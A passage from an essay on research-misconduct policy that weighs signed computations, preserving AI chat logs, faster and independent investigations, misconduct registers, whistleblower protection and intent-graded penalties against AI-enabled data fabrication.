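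K-Veritas can't stop someone who controls the operating system, or who writes a computationally demanding program that prints whatever numbers they want. It never examines the dataset, to protect confidential information, so someone could ask a chatbot to invent 40 patients, run an honest analysis on them and receive a valid signature. Keita and Homan accept that determined cheats will find workarounds, but argue that faking results would at least take more than a text editor.

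That argument fits the deterrence model well. In the earlier example, a deposit rule that made faking as laborious as it used to be would lower the chance of detection and punishment needed for deterrence from 15.3% back to 9.7%, even if auditors caught no more fakes than before.

The requirements would be harder for some groups to meet than for others. Storing terabytes of microscope data is expensive, clinical researchers have to protect patients, and companies may refuse to disclose details of their systems. Keita and Homan propose a basic tier of disclosure for such companies and expect compulsory signing to take three to eight years. To address the concern that a single signing service would have too much power over science, they suggest several independent ones.

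### Keeping the prompts

Preserving chat transcripts would raise s for deliberate fabricators and help clear people who made honest mistakes.

US guidance doesn't yet clearly require universities to secure prompts and chat logs. ORI's *Research Records* (2025) tells them to secure hard drives, laboratory notebooks and raw files with their metadata, not just screenshots. Its examples don't include prompts or chat logs, but it does ask for whatever the researcher used to generate data, and a committee could reasonably decide that this includes a chatbot's history. ORI should state explicitly that it does.

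A duty to preserve records that begins with an allegation will often come too late, since a fabricator can delete the chat the same day they use it. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes treating prompts, outputs and model settings as part of the research record from the start. The university could then freeze the logs after an allegation and before telling the accused, as it already should with other records where possible. Ankura recommends that universities decide in advance which prompts, uploads and intermediate files they would preserve.

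Some research software already keeps such records. The AI assistant described in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) has a notebook that lists each action, the model in use and the files it read or changed. The entries form a hash chain, in which each one depends on the one before, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. But the notebook can't record what happens inside the commands the assistant runs, only how they changed the folder, and it reconstructs work by specialist sub-agents afterwards. Keita and Homan set a stricter standard, under which no important action can take effect until it has been logged. An outside service also signs the start and end of the log, which makes it harder for the owner to rebuild the whole chain later.

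Researchers could reasonably object to a rule that required every prompt to be saved. Prompts can contain unpublished ideas or patients' details, and people who dislike being monitored may switch to personal accounts that the university can't access. A narrower rule would cover only the use of AI to create, alter or analyse data and images, and would require researchers to do that work through a university account. Generating data through a personal account would then be a breach regardless of what the chat contained.

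### Faster cases and outside investigators

The HHS rule sets time limits for universities but none for ORI's review, which took more than 12 years in Ariel Fernández's case. Cutting the delay in the earlier example from five years to two would lower the required chance of detection and punishment from 15.3% to 11.5%, without more detection or heavier penalties.

An office with a backlog and too few investigators can meet a deadline by declining difficult cases, which would improve d at the expense of s. Any deadline should therefore come with enough staff to meet it and a requirement that ORI publish its reason for declining each case.

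Universities also need trained investigators. *Barriers to Investigating and Reporting Research Misconduct* (2024), published by UKRIO, a charity that advises British institutions, reports that employers struggle to find and pay experts for investigation panels, and that panel members have to fit the work around busy jobs. UKRIO wants professional training for investigators across the UK. In the US, ORI is funding projects in 2026 on investigation training and on AI-generated fake citations.

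A university has a conflict of interest when it investigates a professor who brings in grants, and training doesn't remove it. UKRIO found that people who make allegations have a strong perception that employers protect their own, especially senior staff. Loikith and Bauchwitz (2016), in *The Essential Need for Research Misconduct Allegation Audits*, argue that faculty shouldn't investigate their colleagues, just as they shouldn't vote on their colleagues' federal grants. They suggest using independent audit firms or committees convened by the HHS inspector general instead.

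Of 3,561 misconduct allegations in US biomedical research between 1994 and 2011, 87.4% ended before any faculty inquiry or investigation. Many were probably too vague to pursue or outside the Office of Research Integrity's authority, but nobody can check, because universities did not have to keep detailed records of why they dismissed allegations.

The 2024 rule fixes part of this problem. Universities must now document why an allegation did not lead to an inquiry, in enough detail for ORI to review the decision later. According to ACRP's *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026), they must apply the new rule to allegations received since 1 January 2026. ORI could use these records to audit a random sample of dismissals, which would be much cheaper than replacing every university committee. A dean who knew that ORI might read the file would have less reason to dismiss a credible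 complaint.

The evidence that outside investigators reach better results is suggestive at best. Between 2003 and 2010, NSF made an average of 7.0 findings of fabrication or falsification a year against lead researchers and 3.25 against postdocs and students. ORI's findings were disproportionately against junior people. Loikith and Bauchwitz suggest that NSF's inspector general, who can investigate independently, may provide better oversight of senior scientists. But NSF also sends many cases back to universities, and it funds different fields, whose laboratories may have fewer postdocs to accuse.

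An independent investigator can gather better evidence than a university committee, but somebody else may still make the decision. In one NSF case, the inspector general found that one university's committee had not examined the laboratory notebooks behind a disputed paper, and that another university's committee had not contacted key witnesses. The NSF Director's office then overturned the inspector general's finding of misconduct.

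Denmark, Norway and Sweden already have national boards, so a US or British version is plausible. Universities would lose control of cases involving their own staff, and would probably object that outsiders don't understand local practice. UKRIO's more practical objection is that a parliamentary committee's call for a British regulator diverted energy from improvements that institutions could have made immediately.

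### Findings that follow the researcher

Ricky Malhotra could fabricate data at a second university partly because the first kept its investigation confidential. If changing jobs lets a fabricator keep half the value of a career, the loss in the earlier example falls from 100 to 50, and the chance of detection and punishment needed to deter fabrication doubles to about 31%. A register that employers had to consult before hiring would make it harder for fabricators to limit their losses by changing jobs.

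Even official findings can fail to reach a paper's readers. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015) examined 78 publications from trials in which the FDA had found significant violations. Only three mentioned the violations, and no journal published a correction or retraction that addressed them. A register of findings linked to individual papers would warn readers as well as employers.

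UKRIO reports that British employers worry about breaking data protection law and the principles of natural justice if they share suspicions with funders. Those are good reasons to keep unproven allegations out of a register, but weaker reasons to hide a final finding once any appeal is over. UKRIO proposes a national system for collecting and reporting cases, though mainly to measure how common misconduct is.

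An international register would have to include findings made under incompatible rules. Hans Bonde's invented references counted as misconduct in Denmark but probably would not have under the HHS rule. An entry that listed only "research misconduct" would not distinguish him from someone who had invented patients. Each entry should describe what the person did and how deliberate it was, and link to the decision.

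Most entries should also expire. A permanent entry would be a very harsh penalty for a careless reference, and someone who can never recover their reputation has less reason to behave well. A permanent entry seems easier to defend for a researcher who repeatedly invented clinical data.

### Protecting the people who report

AI makes insiders more important as witnesses, because a generated blot has no published duplicate for outsiders to find.

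Suppose colleagues know of half of all fakes and report 31% of those, matching the share of NSF Fellows who said they would report a suspected researcher. About 16% of all fakes would then be reported. Doubling the willingness to report would raise this to 31%, a bigger improvement than the basic 3% audit could offer against a single fake.

Fear discourages reporting, because a postdoc who reports a supervisor may lose a reference, a visa sponsor and a salary. Shaw and Erren (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Protecting Research Integrity*, call for clear reporting routes, career protection, and integrity officers who can open a case without a dean's approval. A funder could protect the postdoc by guaranteeing their salary and finding them another supervisor for the rest of the contract, which would not cost much for one or two people per case.

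Shaw and Erren would also make reporting compulsory. That seems premature, because a frightened postdoc who stayed silent for a month would then have their own offence to hide. UKRIO's alternative is a system for flagging concerns early, without the stigma of a formal accusation. It would probably work particularly well for unchecked AI output, since a colleague could ask about a strange reference before anyone submitted the paper.

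Some complaints are malicious or mistaken, and a protected complainant risks less by making one. Protection should therefore cover people who honestly believe what they report, even if they are wrong, but not people who knowingly lie.

### Penalties graded by intent

Federal rules already distinguish between states of mind. The Office of Research Integrity tells universities that if they find that someone acted recklessly, they can't also find that the person acted knowingly or intentionally. But ordinary carelessness usually brings no federal penalty. Shaw and Erren favour a "pyramid of sanctions", an idea from business regulation in which penalties escalate from mild to severe.

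One possible version for AI cases would look like this.

| Conduct | Example | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | The author spot-checked ten of 40 patients but missed an invented one | Correction only |
| Carelessness | The author never looked up the references | Correction, and certified checks on the next few papers |
| Recklessness | The author knew the chatbot had invented patients before, and didn't look | Supervision with regular checks of raw data |
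| Deliberate fabrication | The author asked for a blot with the expected bands | Debarment and an entry in the register |

Light penalties may work well on careless authors if the penalties are likely enough. In the earlier example, the effort of checking references counted as a loss of 0.1 to the author, far more than the expected loss from a rarely imposed arXiv suspension. For an author who sees a 10% chance of a false reference, a penalty of 3 imposed in half of such cases gives an expected loss of 0.15, which is enough to make checking worthwhile. Automated reference checks could plausibly make a penalty that likely.

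Fabricators may claim to have been careless. If half of them succeed and receive a penalty of 3 instead of 100, the average loss falls to about 52. The chance of detection and punishment needed for deterrence in the AI example then rises from 15.3% to almost 30%, so a badly designed penalty scale could do more harm than AI did.

Provenance rules can reduce that danger. If researchers have to deposit raw files, failing to do so can be a separate offence, with a penalty well above the one for carelessness. A committee would have to prove only that the required files were missing without a good explanation, not what the postdoc intended. China's rules against buying papers have a similar advantage. A deposit rule would punish some disorganised but honest researchers, so it should start with a warning and apply only to data collected after it takes effect.

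### Would better incentives do more?

Audits do not remove the pressure to cheat on a researcher who needs another paper to keep a job. The argument for changing incentives first is that hiring and funding systems create this pressure continually, while penalties deal with one offender at a time. In the deterrence model, rewarding quality over quantity lowers b, and a better research culture raises m.

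Barnett and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which severely punishing labs whose findings failed to replicate did not reverse the decline in quality, because too many other poor performers kept collecting rewards. In their own simulation, auditing 1.35% of papers avoided the decline in 90% of runs when no lab was closed, but in only 71% when auditors closed the worst third of the labs they examined. If audits work mainly by making people more careful, audits that offer help could achieve more than audits that threaten punishment.

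But these simulations concern false findings in general, most of which involve no fabrication. The Dutch survey found no clear link between publication pressure and fabrication or falsification. China's ban on cash bonuses also shows how hard it is to change incentives. Another simulation that Barnett and colleagues cite combined rewards for diligent labs with a loss of funding for fraudulent ones. This combination was fairly successful when the chance of detecting fraud exceeded 75%, so even generous rewards for honesty seem to work better when fraud is likely to be detected.

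AI also weakens the case for relying on incentives alone. When a fake cost 4 to make, reducing the gain from a paper to 3 would have deterred it without any penalty. At a cost of 0.5, the same fake brings a profit of 2.5. Reducing the gain still helps, since the chance of detection and punishment needed to deter the fake falls from 15.3% to about 4%. But to deter it without any penalty, the gain would have to fall below 0.5, and no university could cut the value of a publication that far. I expect better incentives to do most for careless authors and those tempted by small distortions, and detection to matter more for people willing to invent a whole experiment.

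### The case for taking time

Accused researchers have the most to lose from faster punishment. A committee may need months to recover files, find an expert and hear witnesses, and a wrong finding can end an innocent person's career. HHS rules require universities, if asked, to make reasonable efforts to protect or restore the reputations of people they clear, but a university can't make everyone forget an accusation.

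Rushing investigations can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a slow procedure finds against 60% of guilty people and 2% of innocent ones, while a rushed procedure finds against 70% of the guilty and 15% of the innocent. Cheating adds 58 percentage points to an accused person's risk of being found guilty under the slow procedure, but only 55 under the rushed one. Punishing people sooner might make up for the lost deterrence, but the rushed procedure would still harm more innocent people.

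Most of the delay in the worst cases has little to do with the rights of the accused. In Fernández's case, ORI's review took almost five times as long as his appeal. A deadline for ORI would not have shortened his time to respond. Long delays also hurt innocent people, who spend years under suspicion while witnesses forget and files disappear.

Universities and journals can also settle the more urgent question, whether the data are valid, before deciding whether anyone committed fraud. FitzGerald, in *Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud*, argues that the first question is easier to answer and that the two should be handled separately. A journal could ask for the original files, find that they don't support a figure and warn readers within weeks. The university could then take as long as it needed to establish who was responsible and why.

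This separation would protect readers sooner but wouldn't fully protect authors, since even a retraction for an honest mistake can damage a reputation. A journal that warns readers about unreliable data should therefore state that nobody has yet decided whether an author was at fault, and update the warning when the university reaches a decision.
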